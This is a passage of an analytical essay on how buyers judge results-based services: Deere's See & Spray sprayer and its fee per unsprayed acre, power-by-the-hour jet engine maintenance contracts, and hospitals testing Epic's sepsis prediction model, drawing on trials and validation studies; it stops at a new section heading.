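In *Agricultural Deskilling and the Spread of Genetically Modified Cotton in Warangal*, Stone (2007) followed cotton farmers' seed choices in India's Warangal district over several years and found short-lived local fads. Without a trustworthy comparison of seeds, farmers copied neighbours who had no better evidence than they did. Brands changed too fast for anyone to learn from experience which seed suited their land. Stone did not conclude that modern seed always has this effect, and in Gujarat genetically modified cotton seemed to have revived farmers' experimenting.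 Although Stone was not studying software, a recommendation service whose model changes without notice could create the conditions he found in Warangal.

Digital tools can also teach. *Emerging consensus on desirable characteristics of tools to support farmers' management of climate risk in Australia* (Hochman and Carberry, 2011) reports broad agreement among people who worked with such tools that the tools should educate farmers' intuition instead of replacing it with an optimised recommendation. A farmer who tries twenty possible seasons in a simulator gets practice that would otherwise take twenty years. This was a consensus about good design, not a measurement of what farmers had learned.

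None of these studies tested the same farmers' judgement before and after they began using digital advice, so they cannot show whether it makes farmers better or worse judges. Strip trials would make such a test fairly easy. Researchers could give the software's recommendations to half of the farmers, chosen at random. Before harvest, and before anyone has consulted the software, each farmer would write down which strip in each pair they expect to yield more, and by how much. After three or four seasons, researchers could compare the accuracy of the two groups' predictions.

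## A John Deere sprayer billed by the acres it leaves unsprayed

A fertiliser recommendation is hard to price by its result, because neither buyer nor seller knows what the crop would have yielded without it. Weed spraying seems easier to price, since a sprayer can record where it sprayed. Deere's See & Spray system uses cameras to find weeds and sprays only those spots. In 2025 Deere began charging a per-acre fee for it, only on acres where the system was on and did not spray. A farmer can check the number of unsprayed acres fairly easily, but it takes more work to find out whether the system should have sprayed some of them.

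### How the sprayer finds weeds

The earliest version, from 2021, could only detect green plants on bare fallow ground. According to AgriNews' *Deere highlights updated sprayer technology* (2026), the system now distinguishes weeds from corn, soybeans, cotton and several other crops. Its cameras sit along a boom up to 120 feet wide, and John Deere (2025) says they scan more than 2,500 square feet a second.

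For each pixel in an image, the software estimates the probability that it shows a weed, a crop plant or neither. If the probability of a weed exceeds a threshold, the processors locate the plant and open every nozzle whose droplets can reach it. A diagram from LandMark, a Deere dealer, shows nine nozzles spraying a single weed from a high boom with wide-angle tips, and five with narrower tips. The area sprayed therefore depends on the equipment as well as the weeds.

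It also depends on a five-level setting called spray sensitivity, which changes the threshold. In the 2022 software the threshold was 0.4 at the highest sensitivity, 0.7 at medium and 0.9 at the lowest. At the lowest level, the sprayer sprayed a plant only if the software estimated a more than 90 per cent chance that it was a weed. Small weeds are the hardest to detect, so they are the most likely to escape spraying.

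In *Commercial sprayer efficiency for application success on targeted weeds*, Avent, Norsworthy and colleagues (2025) measured how many weeds escape the sprayer. They marked thousands of weeds with stakes in 11 experiments across five states, added blue dye to the herbicide and checked which plants turned blue. The sprayer hit 91 per cent of inch-tall pigweed between soybean rows at its highest sensitivity, 73 per cent at medium and 53 per cent at the lowest. Palmer amaranth, the most troublesome pigweed in Arkansas, can grow nearly a foot in a week, so a seedling that escapes one spraying may be too big to kill at the next.

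### What the farmer pays for

Before 2025, farmers paid for every acre they drove over with See & Spray on, whether or not it sprayed, according to Farm Journal's *Call Your Dealer* (2024). Deere then introduced the Application Savings Guarantee, under which a farmer pays $5 for each unsprayed acre of growing crop and $1 for each unsprayed acre of fallow land, according to John Deere's *Getting Started with See & Spray™ Premium*. Deere seems to have dropped the fallow fee since then. In *See & Spray Gen 2*, it promises fallow passes at no additional cost on any sprayer with the system.

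This price protects a farmer with very weedy fields, who used to pay for the cameras even if the machine sprayed almost everything. It also changed Deere's incentive, because the company used to earn the same from an acre whether the sprayer treated it or skipped it, and now earns nothing from a sprayed acre.

A Deere marketing manager summed up the guarantee as "If See & Spray doesn't save you money, you don't pay." But according to a footnote to John Deere's terms, "savings" refers only to the volume sprayed and "does not encompass other cost factors or expenses".

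A grower can owe Deere for unsprayed acres and still lose money by choosing See & Spray. In *Opportunity Costs to Consider when Adopting See & Spray™ Technology*, Avent, Norsworthy and colleagues compared new sprayers with and without the system. With herbicide at $8 an acre, a soybean grower with average weeds would lose about $1.50 an acre by choosing Premium, the cheaper See & Spray model, because it costs more and drives more slowly than a sprayer without the system. That loss includes the roughly $2.70 an acre the grower would owe Deere because the sprayer would leave more than half of the field unsprayed. Premium starts to pay at a herbicide cost of around $11 an acre.

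Deere's own equipment counts the acres. The licence for the 2024 season (John Deere, 2023) predates the guarantee, but it shows how much control the company has over the system. The sprayer had to connect to Deere's Operations Center at least every three days while the system was in use. Deere could collect data from the machine, update its software and switch the features off remotely when the licence ended. Customers could see the count online and had 30 days to ask for a review through their dealer.

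In John Deere (2024), a company representative says that Operations Center "shows you the receipts", meaning maps of what the machine sprayed and how much herbicide it saved compared with spraying the whole field. The seller produces these records, but the farmer can check them independently against the amount of spray used. If the sprayer applies 15 gallons to each sprayed acre, spraying 600 acres of a 1,000-acre farm takes 9,000 gallons. A farmer who mixed 10,500 gallons and has none left must have sprayed about 700 acres, so a bill for 400 unsprayed acres would overcharge the farmer for about 100 acres, or about $500.

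### Three years of soybeans in Arkansas

A farmer can't tell what happened to the weeds from how much herbicide is left in the tank. The best evidence comes from a University of Arkansas trial that began in 2022, led by the weed scientist Jason Norsworthy. Blue River Technology, the Deere subsidiary that developed See & Spray, paid for the trial with the farmer-funded United Soybean Board.

The researchers broadcast the same herbicides on all 18 plots at planting. After the soybeans emerged, they sprayed each plot twice more each year. They broadcast these later sprayings on six plots, used a See & Spray prototype at its highest sensitivity on another six, and used the same machine at its lowest sensitivity on the remaining six. Each plot kept the same treatment for three years, so weeds that escaped in one year could seed the next year's weeds.

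Lovett (2025), in *Precision Agriculture Research Measures Effectiveness of See & Spray Technology*, reports that the system cut herbicide use by 43 to 59 per cent. Those figures closely match the reductions at the highest and lowest settings for the first spraying after emergence. The table gives three-year averages, except in the last row.

| Measure | Broadcast | Highest sensitivity | Lowest sensitivity |
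|---|---|---|---|
| Area sprayed, first pass after emergence | 100% | 58% | 41% |
| Cost of both passes, per acre | $92 | $57 | $48 |
| Soybean yield, bushels per acre | 63 | 65 | 67 |
| Pigweeds left to set seed at harvest, per acre | 108 | 139 | 558 |
| Yearly growth in weed numbers | 67% | 67% | 262% |
| Extra pigweed seedlings from a square metre of soil after three years | 783 | 1,077 | 2,246 |

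The costs include machinery, labour and Deere's fee. The lowest of the three settings was the best by the farm's accounts for the year. It used the least herbicide, cost the least and had the highest yield, perhaps because herbicide also stresses the soybeans. But it controlled weeds less well, and most of the cost of that would come later.

According to Lovett, the pigweed population grew by 280 per cent a year at the lowest setting. The researchers later calculated 262 per cent for all weeds together. Both figures are for growing plants. To measure the seeds in the soil, the team took soil samples at the start and end of the trial and counted the pigweed that sprouted from them in a greenhouse. The count rose under every treatment, but it rose nearly three times as much at the lowest setting as under broadcasting.

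The way the herbicides were applied also let weeds through. Most Arkansas buyers choose Premium, which has a single tank, and the researchers imitated it by putting two kinds of herbicide in the targeted spray. One kills weeds that are already up, and the other, a residual, stays in the soil and kills seedlings as they emerge. Ground that the sprayer skipped got no fresh residual, and many new weeds came up there. See & Spray Ultimate has two tanks and can broadcast the residual while it targets the other herbicide, so it would probably have let fewer weeds through at the lowest setting. Norsworthy advises Premium owners to apply the residual in a separate pass, which is another cost that the guarantee does not account for.

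The trial used one site and a strong herbicide at planting, and the newest machines have better cameras. Weeds may also have spread seed between plots, which would make the gap between the treatments look smaller than it was. Lovett gives an estimate that misuse of the system could cost Arkansas growers more than $60 million a year. That equals one extra spraying on three million acres at $20 an acre, so it is better read as a scenario than a forecast.

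### Who chooses the setting

The farmer or hired operator chooses the sprayer's sensitivity, from 1 to 5, on the display in the cab, according to *John Deere See & Spray*, a setup guide from the dealer Koenig Equipment. Neither this guide nor LandMark's checklist mentions a factory default, so a new owner's starting setting may depend on the dealer.

LandMark recommends the high setting for normal spraying and the highest for fields with velvetleaf, and warns that anything below the highest "will intentionally ignore weeds". It puts killing weeds ahead of saving chemical, whereas a dealer that wanted to maximise Deere's fee would do the opposite.

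University advice is similar. In *Optimizing John Deere See & Spray™*, Avent, Norsworthy and colleagues advise growers to use at least the high setting against pigweed and to keep the lowest for jobs such as removing volunteer crops, the large plants that grow from grain spilled at the previous harvest. They tested settings above and below the high one but not the high setting itself, so its hit rate is an estimate.

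The medium setting is harder to judge. In an earlier two-year trial, Avent, Norsworthy and colleagues found that a medium setting saved 28 to 62 per cent of the herbicide sprayed after emergence and controlled weeds comparably to broadcasting (*Comparing herbicide application methods with See & Spray™ technology in soybean*, 2024). But in the five-state test, medium missed about a quarter of the inch-tall pigweeds, and two seasons is a short time for escaped weeds to build up.

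The cab display doesn't show the operator any of these hit rates. It names the five sensitivity levels but, as Avent and colleagues point out, gives neither the threshold nor the size of weed that each level will catch. It also has a camera view that colours detected weeds blue, and Koenig Equipment suggests switching between low and high sensitivity to see how many small weeds the low setting misses. This is a good quick test for someone who can recognise a pigweed seedling.

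Deere still has some influence over the setting, because a software update can change the threshold behind each name. A farmer who stays on medium for three years may not get the same treatment each year. The little evidence available does not suggest that Deere has changed the thresholds to spray less. Its customers cut herbicide use by an average of 59 per cent in 2024 and by nearly 50 per cent in 2025, the first year of the guarantee. But weeds were worse in 2025, so the two years are not directly comparable.

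### Trials of yield and profit

Results were more favourable in several trials that John Deere commissioned from universities and other outside researchers, who tested the product on soybeans in seven states, including Arkansas. Yields averaged 2 bushels an acre more than with broadcasting, and the largest gain was 4.8 bushels. Deere paid for this research, but it also partly funded the Arkansas trial that found the problem with the lowest setting. The yield gain is plausible in any case, since the Arkansas plots had one too.

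Beck's Hybrids, a seed company, has run its own tests. Koenig Equipment, which sells the machines, summarises them in its *Soybean Sprayer Application Study* (2025) without saying who paid for them. Premium raised yields by 2.6 bushels an acre in 2025 and Ultimate by 1.4. Over two years, Premium saved $23 an acre in herbicide and returned $56 after Deere's fee. More than half of the return must have come from something other than herbicide, presumably the extra yield, so a farmer who doesn't get the extra bushels should expect much less.

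*Smart Sprayer Study Confirms AI's Cost-Cutting Capabilities* (2026), from the Weed Science Society of America, describes field experiments in Kansas and Illinois in which AI-equipped sprayers also reduced herbicide use and costs for corn and soybeans. There is no longer much doubt that targeted spraying can save herbicide, but it is harder to predict from these results what the weeds will be like on a particular farm after five years.

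### A thousand acres at $5

Suppose a farmer makes one spraying pass over 1,000 acres of soybeans, with herbicide that costs $20 an acre. The machine sprays 60 per cent of the land at a higher sensitivity and 40 per cent at a lower one, a gap close to that between the two settings in the Arkansas trial.

| | Sprays 60% | Sprays 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Acres left unsprayed | 400 | 600 |
| Fee to Deere | $2,000 | $3,000 |
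| Herbicide | $12,000 | $8,000 |
| Farmer's total this year | $14,000 | $11,000 |

Broadcasting would have cost $20,000 in herbicide, so both settings save money. With the lower setting, Deere earns $1,000 more and the farmer spends $3,000 less. Deere has not overcharged the farmer, and both have reason to be pleased.

Suppose the lower setting misses enough pigweed to require extra spraying later. Three years at that setting save the farmer $9,000, which is also the cost of one additional application on 450 acres. If the surviving weeds become resistant to the herbicide, the loss could be much larger, because the farmer would need a more expensive product every year. These costs don't appear on Deere's bill, and the farmer would probably attribute them to a bad year for weeds.

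The bill wouldn't reveal a problem either. Deere supplied the Arkansas researchers with records from about 16,000 commercially sprayed fields. In the middle half of the soybean fields, Avent and colleagues report, the machines sprayed between 25 and 66 per cent of the area, so neither 40 nor 60 per cent would look unusual. A Minnesota customer quoted by John Deere (2024) sprayed only 11 per cent of the farm's corn acres after emergence. That could mean the fields had very few weeds or the sprayer missed a lot of them, and the percentage alone doesn't show which.

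The example shows an incentive but is not evidence that Deere acts on it. The incentive is also weaker over a longer period. If missed weeds eventually forced the machine to spray 80 per cent of the farm, Deere's fee would fall to $1,000, and the farmer might give up the system. In Daily (2026), *Inside John Deere's tech innovation strategy*, the Deere executive Matt Percy says recurring revenue lets the company keep improving its technology. A company that depends on renewals has a reason to care about next year's weeds. The farmer has a stronger reason, but may not know that spraying less this year is causing those weeds.

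### What a flat price changes

For the 2026 season Deere added an unlimited licence at $28,000 a year, which equals the fee for 5,600 unsprayed acres at $5 each. If the sprayer leaves half the ground it covers unsprayed, a farm would need to cover about 11,200 acres a year to break even. Acres count each time the sprayer crosses them, so covering 5,600 acres twice would be enough.

Under this flat-price licence, Deere earns the same whether the machine sprays or skips an acre, so it no longer gains from a lower sensitivity during the season. The farmer, however, now has a slightly stronger reason to undertreat the field. Skipping an acre saves $20 in herbicide, and the farmer keeps all of it instead of paying a $5 fee.

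### Leaving a strip to compare

The farmer mainly lacks a comparison. Most farmers can recognise a field full of pigweed, and the maps show where the machine sprayed but not how many weeds would have survived if it had sprayed the whole field.

A few broadcast strips in each field would supply this. The operator can switch to broadcasting with one button, and someone can then count the weeds in the strips and in the ground beside them. LandMark already tells customers to check their fields 24 to 36 hours after spraying. A second count just before harvest matters more for this purpose, because it catches the weeds about to drop seed. A farmer who wants to know why weeds survived could also add dye to the tank, as the researchers did, to distinguish plants the spray missed from plants it hit but didn't kill.

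The difference should be much easier to see than a 3-bushel gain in a fertiliser trial. At the Arkansas rates, a scout who covered a tenth of an acre would find about 11 surviving pigweeds after broadcasting and 56 after See & Spray at the lowest setting. Weeds grow in patches, so one pair of strips could still be misleading, but several pairs would probably reveal a problem of that size. At $20 an acre for herbicide, broadcasting costs about $7.50 an acre more than targeted spraying that covers half the ground. Broadcasting 20 acres of strips would add about $150, plus the scout's time.

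Deere's newest sprayers could help with the scouting, because from 2027 their cameras will map weeds on every pass, even when the machine is spraying the whole field. But the map will miss any weed the software fails to detect, so someone still has to walk at least part of the field. A farmer who would rather hire someone to do this could use an independent crop consultant, who has less at stake in the findings than the dealer.

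The strips should stay in the same place for several years, because a missed weed does most of its harm through the seed it leaves. They also need to be wide, with the weeds counted near the middle, since pigweed can spread more than five metres in a year. The farmer should write down the sensitivity setting and software version each season. Otherwise, if an update caused a sudden rise in weeds, nobody would think to check it.

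## Jet engines by the hour: buying a result without the repair skill

Airlines paid for engines by result long before farmers paid for unsprayed acres. Many airlines have other companies, often the manufacturer, overhaul their engines, and their aircraft still fly reliably. This makes jet engines the best counterexample to the worry that buyers won't get good work once they no longer do it themselves.

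### Who profits when an engine breaks

An airline can buy engine maintenance in two main ways. Under a time-and-materials contract, it pays for labour and parts each time an engine goes to the workshop. Under an hourly contract, often called "power by the hour" after a Rolls-Royce trademark, it pays the manufacturer a fee for every hour the engine flies, usually with a guaranteed minimum per quarter. The manufacturer then pays for repairs and scheduled maintenance.

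Suppose, with invented numbers, that a workshop visit costs the manufacturer $3 million. The manufacturer bills $4 million per visit under the first kind of contract and $1,200 per flight hour under the second. The table shows what changes if the engine flies 4,190 hours between visits instead of 3,400.

| Per flying hour | 3,400 hours between visits | 4,190 hours between visits |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's profit, paid per repair | $294 | $239 |
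| Manufacturer's profit, paid per hour | $318 | $484 |
| Airline's cost, paying per repair | $1,176 | $955 |
| Airline's cost, paying per hour | $1,200 | $1,200 |

A manufacturer paid by the hour gains when its engines become more reliable, while one paid per repair loses money. This works even if the airline knows nothing about turbine blades. The airline gets none of the savings on repairs until it negotiates a new fee, but it benefits immediately from having its aircraft on the ground less, which can be worth more. A major workshop visit takes about five weeks, and an unexpected failure on a full wide-body aircraft can cost the airline hundreds of thousands of dollars a day.

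Both sides want the engine back in the air, but the manufacturer has much less at stake than the airline. If the engine would have flown 12 hours a day, the manufacturer in this example loses $14,400 in fees for each day the engine is on the ground.

An airline may also learn something about the engine from the offer of an hourly contract, since a manufacturer that expected frequent breakdowns would have to charge a high fee or lose money. *Signaling New Product Reliability with After-Sales Service Contracts* (Bakshi, Kim and Savva, 2015) examines this kind of signal for new products, whose buyers have no repair history to consult.

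### What happened to Rolls-Royce engines

In *Impact of Performance-Based Contracting on Product Reliability*, Guajardo, Cohen and colleagues (2012) tested whether hourly contracts make engines more reliable. Rolls-Royce provided the records and some of the funding. A 2009 version of the study covers 763 engines, which were removed from aircraft for repair or maintenance 1,076 times between 2002 and 2007. The engines belonged to 62 customers, and 79 per cent of them were on hourly contracts. The researchers measured reliability as the average number of flying hours between removals.

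In an initial comparison, engines on hourly contracts flew 3,369 hours between removals, compared with 3,712 for engines on time and materials. These figures don't isolate the effect of the contracts, because airlines chose their own. One of the researchers, Serguei Netessine, told Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, that airlines that plan to use an aircraft heavily are more likely to choose the hourly contract. Similarly, people who drive a lot have more reason to buy an extended warranty, and their cars may break down more often even if the warranty improves the repairs.

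The researchers therefore estimated two equations together:

hours between removals = effects of age and engine model + δ × H + ε

H = 1 if (effects of fleet size and engine model + υ) > 0, and 0 otherwise

H is 1 for an engine on an hourly contract, and δ is the effect of that contract. The unmeasured influences on reliability are grouped in ε, and those on the choice of contract in υ. If airlines that wear out their engines prefer hourly contracts, ε and υ will be negatively correlated, and a simple comparison will make the contracts look worse for reliability than they are. The estimated correlation was −0.46. After allowing for it, the researchers found that an hourly contract added 790 flying hours between removals, an increase of about a fifth.

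The 2009 version estimates the gain at 10 to 25 per cent across different versions of the model, and the published article estimates it at 25 to 40 per cent. The size of the gain is quite uncertain. In the 2009 version, the 90 per cent confidence interval ran from 32 to 1,548 hours after allowing for similarities between engines of the same airline.

The correction also relies on fleet size, because larger airlines chose hourly contracts more often. It assumes that fleet size has no other connection with reliability. If large airlines also fly easier routes or treat their engines more gently, some of the 790 hours is due to those differences rather than to the contract.

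According to a footnote, Rolls-Royce told the researchers that independent contractors did the maintenance for most of the time-and-materials removals, so the comparison is partly between Rolls-Royce's workshops and other companies' workshops. Rolls-Royce may have done better work because it was paid per flying hour, or because it knew its own engines.

But the study may understate the benefit. It suggests that redesigning the engine could be the most important thing a manufacturer does for reliability. A better design would help airlines on both contracts, so a comparison of engines of the same model would mostly miss that improvement.

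Overall, this is good evidence that buyers can get better maintenance by changing what they pay for, without learning to do it themselves. The researchers had no price data, so the study doesn't show whether buyers paid a fair price, and they list this as an open question.

### Why engine makers know about parts they don't make

Engine makers are also buyers, and they have been more cautious about giving up expertise. Brusoni, Prencipe and Pavitt (2001), in *Knowledge specialization, organizational coupling, and the boundaries of the firm*, studied how engine makers dealt with changes in engine control systems, which regulate things like fuel flow. They found that the companies needed to know more than their own production required.

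They give two reasons. The technologies in an engine develop at different speeds, and changing one part can affect others in ways nobody predicted. For example, the supplier of a new electronic control unit may deliver exactly what the engine maker ordered, but the unit may command the fuel valve faster than the valve can move. Each supplier could truthfully say its part works. Somebody has to understand both parts well enough to find the problem, preferably before ordering them.

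Prencipe (2000) argues that engine makers need to understand the inner workings of components, not just how they fit together, to specify, assess, test and integrate what they buy. Turkina, Van Assche and Mudambi (2025) argue that the companies coordinating engine supply chains need broad technical knowledge, and that this knowledge becomes a greater advantage as engines grow more complex.

The engine makers kept their understanding of parts that they had stopped producing, as some companies retained capability when they outsourced their IT. This partly supports the optimists. But the engine makers are specialists who test these parts and build them into engines, which gives them much more relevant practice than an airline gets from only flying the finished engine.

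### How an airline can judge the result

Airlines can manage with less knowledge partly because flying hours are easy to count. An airline logs its own hours and can check the bill against them, whereas Deere's equipment counts the acres that Deere bills for. The airline will also notice if an engine is removed early, because that leaves a gap in the timetable.

The result is also fairly modest. Grubic and Jennions (2018), in *Do outcome-based contracts exist?*, distinguish contracts that sell the availability of a machine from those that sell an economic result, and doubt that the second kind exists. Even power by the hour, the most famous example, may only sell availability. An airline buys an engine that is ready to fly and still bears the risk of weak ticket sales. If the manufacturer promised to raise the airline's profit, the two would have to agree on what the profit would otherwise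 have been.

Regulators check some of the things an airline would struggle to check itself. American and European authorities certify engines, parts and workshops, and limit how many flights an airline may make with critical parts such as rotors. Airlines and manufacturers must also report certain failures, which can reveal a pattern that no single airline would see. However, regulators are mainly concerned with safety, and a safe engine can still need workshop repairs twice as often as the airline expected.

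Large buyers can share information about that. The International Air Transport Association (IATA) says it represents more than 370 airlines with about 85 per cent of the world's air traffic (IATA, 2026). IATA's *Aviation supply chain* describes an online platform that analyses the availability, use and shortages of parts.

Other companies still have the repair skill. Some airlines have their own workshops, which also overhaul other airlines' engines. One weakness of hourly payment is that a manufacturer near the end of a contract could save money by skipping work whose absence would show only later, much as the weeds a sprayer misses do most of their harm in later years. Leasing companies help with this because they have to find another customer for a returned engine, which gives them a reason to inspect it.

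These checks could weaken if hourly contracts became universal. Guajardo and colleagues started with nine Rolls-Royce models but had to drop four because every engine of those models was on an hourly contract, which left no other engines for comparison. An airline with one of those models would have had the same problem. It could still compare its engines with other airlines', but the manufacturer maintained all of them.

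### Access to manuals and parts

An independent workshop is a check on the manufacturer only if it can get the manuals and parts. Airlines have long complained that engine makers restrict competition from these workshops and keep prices high. IATA complained to the European Commission, then reached an agreement with CFM International, a joint venture of GE Aerospace and Safran that is the world's largest supplier of commercial aircraft engines. AviationPros' *IATA, CFM International Sign Pro-Competitive Agreement on Engine Maintenance* (2018) reported the deal in July 2018. In January 2026, the two sides extended it to February 2033.

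CFM's conduct policies, the core of the agreement, let workshops use its engine manual without paying a fee, even on engines that contain other companies' parts. CFM must also honour a warranty on its own part unless its engineers show that another company's part or repair caused the failure. It must then give the airline a copy of their analysis. If the airline responds with more data, CFM must either repeat the analysis or explain why the data don't justify repeating it.

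This is much better than a bare refusal, but the airline needs someone who can read an engineering analysis and knows what data to challenge it with. An airline that still disagrees can ask an independent trustee for an opinion or go to binding arbitration. IATA gave up making formal complaints to courts or competition authorities about the practices the agreement covers, though individual airlines can still do so.

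Under the agreement, CFM promised not to sign exclusive parts agreements with airlines unless they ask for them, except in contracts where CFM takes on the risk of overhaul costs, as it would under an hourly contract. CFM has a reasonable argument for this exception, since a company that pays for the repairs will want to choose the parts. CFM must also offer another type of contract to any airline that asks. Still, each airline that chooses the hourly contract may leave less work for the independent shops that other airlines rely on for a comparison.

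Competition to overhaul the older CFM56 engine seems healthy. CFM's president says that close to 40 workshops compete for the work and that CFM does only about a third of it. The newer LEAP engine has six main independent providers and more than a dozen other licensed shops. GE agreed in 2018 to apply the same policies to its own commercial engines, according to International Airport Review, but the agreement does not bind Rolls-Royce or Pratt & Whitney.

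Regulators have won a narrower concession from Pratt & Whitney's Canadian sister company, which makes turboprop engines. According to Willkie's *European Commission ends antitrust inquiry into Pratt & Whitney* (2026), the Commission was concerned that the company's contracts kept independent suppliers from getting used engines and the certification they need to sell parts from them. It closed the case in August 2026 after the company changed the terms. The changes do not cover Pratt & Whitney's large jet engines or new parts from other manufacturers, according to ATCNews' *Pratt & Whitney Canada's Contract Changes* (2026).

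### Knowing that the service is bad and being unable to leave

Recent shortages have shown that a buyer can judge a service correctly and still have little power over the provider. Pratt & Whitney's geared turbofan (GTF) engines power many new single-aisle aircraft. Airlines could see the problem without engineering expertise, because in March 2025, 648 of these aircraft were on the ground, waiting for a workshop, a spare engine or parts. That was 28 per cent of the GTF fleet, according to AFM's *Engine MRO Bottlenecks Disrupting Airline Operations* (2026).

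But airlines could not easily take their business elsewhere. Campbell's *IATA urges action to boost the aviation supply chain* (2026) reports that manufacturers had a backlog of more than 18,000 orders by June 2026, so airlines would have had to wait for replacement aircraft. Independent workshops could not help much without parts. ATCNews' *Urgent Action Needed to Ease Engine MRO Bottlenecks* (2026) lists restricted access to the maintenance market among the causes of the disruption, along with engines that wore out too soon and shortages of parts and spare engines.

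IATA estimates that supply problems added $5.7 billion to airlines' engine leasing and maintenance costs in 2025. Airlines spent $2.6 billion of this on leasing extra engines because their own were spending longer in the workshop, and $3.1 billion on additional maintenance, mainly because they had to keep older aircraft flying. IATA represents the airlines in these disputes. Its estimate does not measure what manufacturers gained by restricting competition, and an open repair market would not have made the original engines more durable.

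Hourly contracts can't be blamed for the shortage either, since a manufacturer paid by the hour loses fees while the aircraft is grounded and has to pay for the extra repairs. The manufacturer also has to decide whose engine to repair first when there are too few workshops and parts. An airline can count the days its own engine waits, but it would need to see the rest of the queue to know whether it was treated fairly.

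## Hospitals: testing the AI they buy, and doctors' skills after using it

An airline can judge an engine partly by counting the hours it flies. A hospital has no equally simple measure for software that warns doctors when patients are becoming dangerously ill, because the doctors might have noticed the problem without the warning. The hospital therefore has to test the software, and many hospitals have never had anyone who could do that. Using AI may also weaken doctors' own skills, a possible effect that researchers have begun to measure in colonoscopy.

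### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe response to infection in which a patient's organs begin to fail. About one in three people who die in American hospitals have it, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, the leading American supplier of electronic health records, released a model that gives each patient a sepsis score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Staff receive an alert when the score passes a threshold. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

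An alert of this kind is close to a credence good. If a doctor responds with antibiotics and the patient recovers, the doctor can't tell whether the patient was about to develop sepsis or never needed the drugs.

Epic reported an accuracy of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. This figure is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published an external validation, meaning a test by someone other than the maker on data the maker did not choose. They compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019, and measured an accuracy of 0.63.

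Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays. The model missed 1,709 of them, about two thirds, even though it raised an alert in 6,971 stays. Only about one alert in eight was correct, and most of the correct alerts were for patients who received antibiotics promptly. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated in time, so staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find each one.

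The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains the gap between the two accuracy figures. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset to when a doctor intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition that matters less to hospitals and patients. A hospital with only Epic's figures could not have worked out how accurate the model would be under another definition.

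The original model also used antibiotic orders. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders antibiotics, the score rises, and the software appears to have predicted what the doctor already suspected. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions* (2024) reports that the model did no better than a coin toss when researchers used only data from before patients were tested or treated.

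Michigan's 2021 result was fairly typical. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies of the original model and found an average accuracy of 0.65. But performance varied a good deal. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

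A model that ranks patients poorly can still be useful if its alerts make staff act sooner. *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research on its sepsis early warning* (Siwicki) describes a study at MetroHealth, a Cleveland hospital, in which the alerts led to faster antibiotics and better outcomes without an increase in harmful treatment. A hospital deciding whether to keep the software would want to know both the accuracy of the scores, which the Michigan researchers measured, and the effect of giving them to staff, which MetroHealth measured.

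### What Epic changed

Epic released a second version in 2022. It adopted Sepsis-3, an international definition based on suspected infection and signs of organ failure, and switched to a more flexible statistical method. It also let each hospital train the model on its own patients' data. In a statement reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Epic said that Sepsis-3 had not existed when it developed the first model. *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the company also objected that critics were still testing the old version.

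Independent tests have since confirmed that the new version is better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. The new model's accuracy ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 and the old model's from 0.65 to 0.84. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86 for the new model, so this time its figures were about right. The new model also remained fairly accurate when the researchers counted only scores from before doctors showed any sign of suspecting sepsis.

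False alarms are still common. With the threshold set to catch 60 per cent of cases, between 13 and 26 per cent of the patients the model flagged had sepsis, about twice the old model's share. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis within 12 hours.

The right threshold also differed greatly between hospitals. Michigan had to set it at 14 to catch 60 per cent of its cases, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could catch the same share at 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's setting, it would have missed more patients, and nothing on the screen would have warned the staff.

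The study was careful, but the researchers applied Sepsis-3 in a way that counts a patient as having sepsis only if a doctor eventually orders cultures and antibiotics. Patients whose sepsis nobody ever recognised are therefore counted as not having it, although they are the patients a hospital would most like the software to find. The study also didn't measure whether the new model saves lives.

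By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organisations were still using the old one. Switching takes work because each hospital has to prepare its own data for the new model. A lack of published evidence is unlikely to be the main reason some hadn't switched, since researchers had been criticising the old version for four years.

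### What a hospital needs for its own test

Mass General Brigham, a large health system in Massachusetts, tested the new version before deciding whether to use it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes the test. Staff matched each of the model's inputs to the corresponding item in their records and trained the model on about 250,000 earlier visits. They then ran it for five and a half months, storing the scores without showing them to doctors.

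Next the team had to determine which patients actually had sepsis. They wrote database queries for three official definitions and checked them against 35 patient records. The same 198,494 visits contained 5,832 cases under one definition and 2,366 under another. At thresholds that balanced missed cases against false alarms, 11.4 per cent of flagged patients had sepsis under Sepsis-3, compared with 5.9 per cent under a definition designed for public health surveillance. Someone who understands both medicine and statistics has to decide which figure matters for the hospital's purpose.

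The contract also has to let the hospital extract the scores and, if other buyers are to benefit, publish the results. Epic's customers have published both good and unfavourable results, so its terms evidently allow this. Dutta and colleagues note that full details of the model's development are available to Epic's customers. An outside tester would probably need a customer's help.

Small hospitals also see too few cases to judge a model on their own. Two of Mass General Brigham's nine hospitals were very small and remote, and together they had 102 cases during the test, or about 51 each. If the model caught 60 per cent of the cases at one of them, the margin of error would run from about 47 to 73 per cent. Even with an excellent statistician, that hospital could not tell a good model from a mediocre one in half a year. Like the farmers with too few test strips, small hospitals would do better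 to pool their results.

A test is more reliable if the hospital runs it before switching on the alerts. Once doctors see the alerts, an alert can prompt them to order antibiotics, and that order later counts as evidence of sepsis, which makes the model look more accurate. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to run both versions without showing doctors the alerts, but their hospitals already depended on the alerts for patient care, so they had to test the new model while doctors were using it.

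### Which hospitals test their AI

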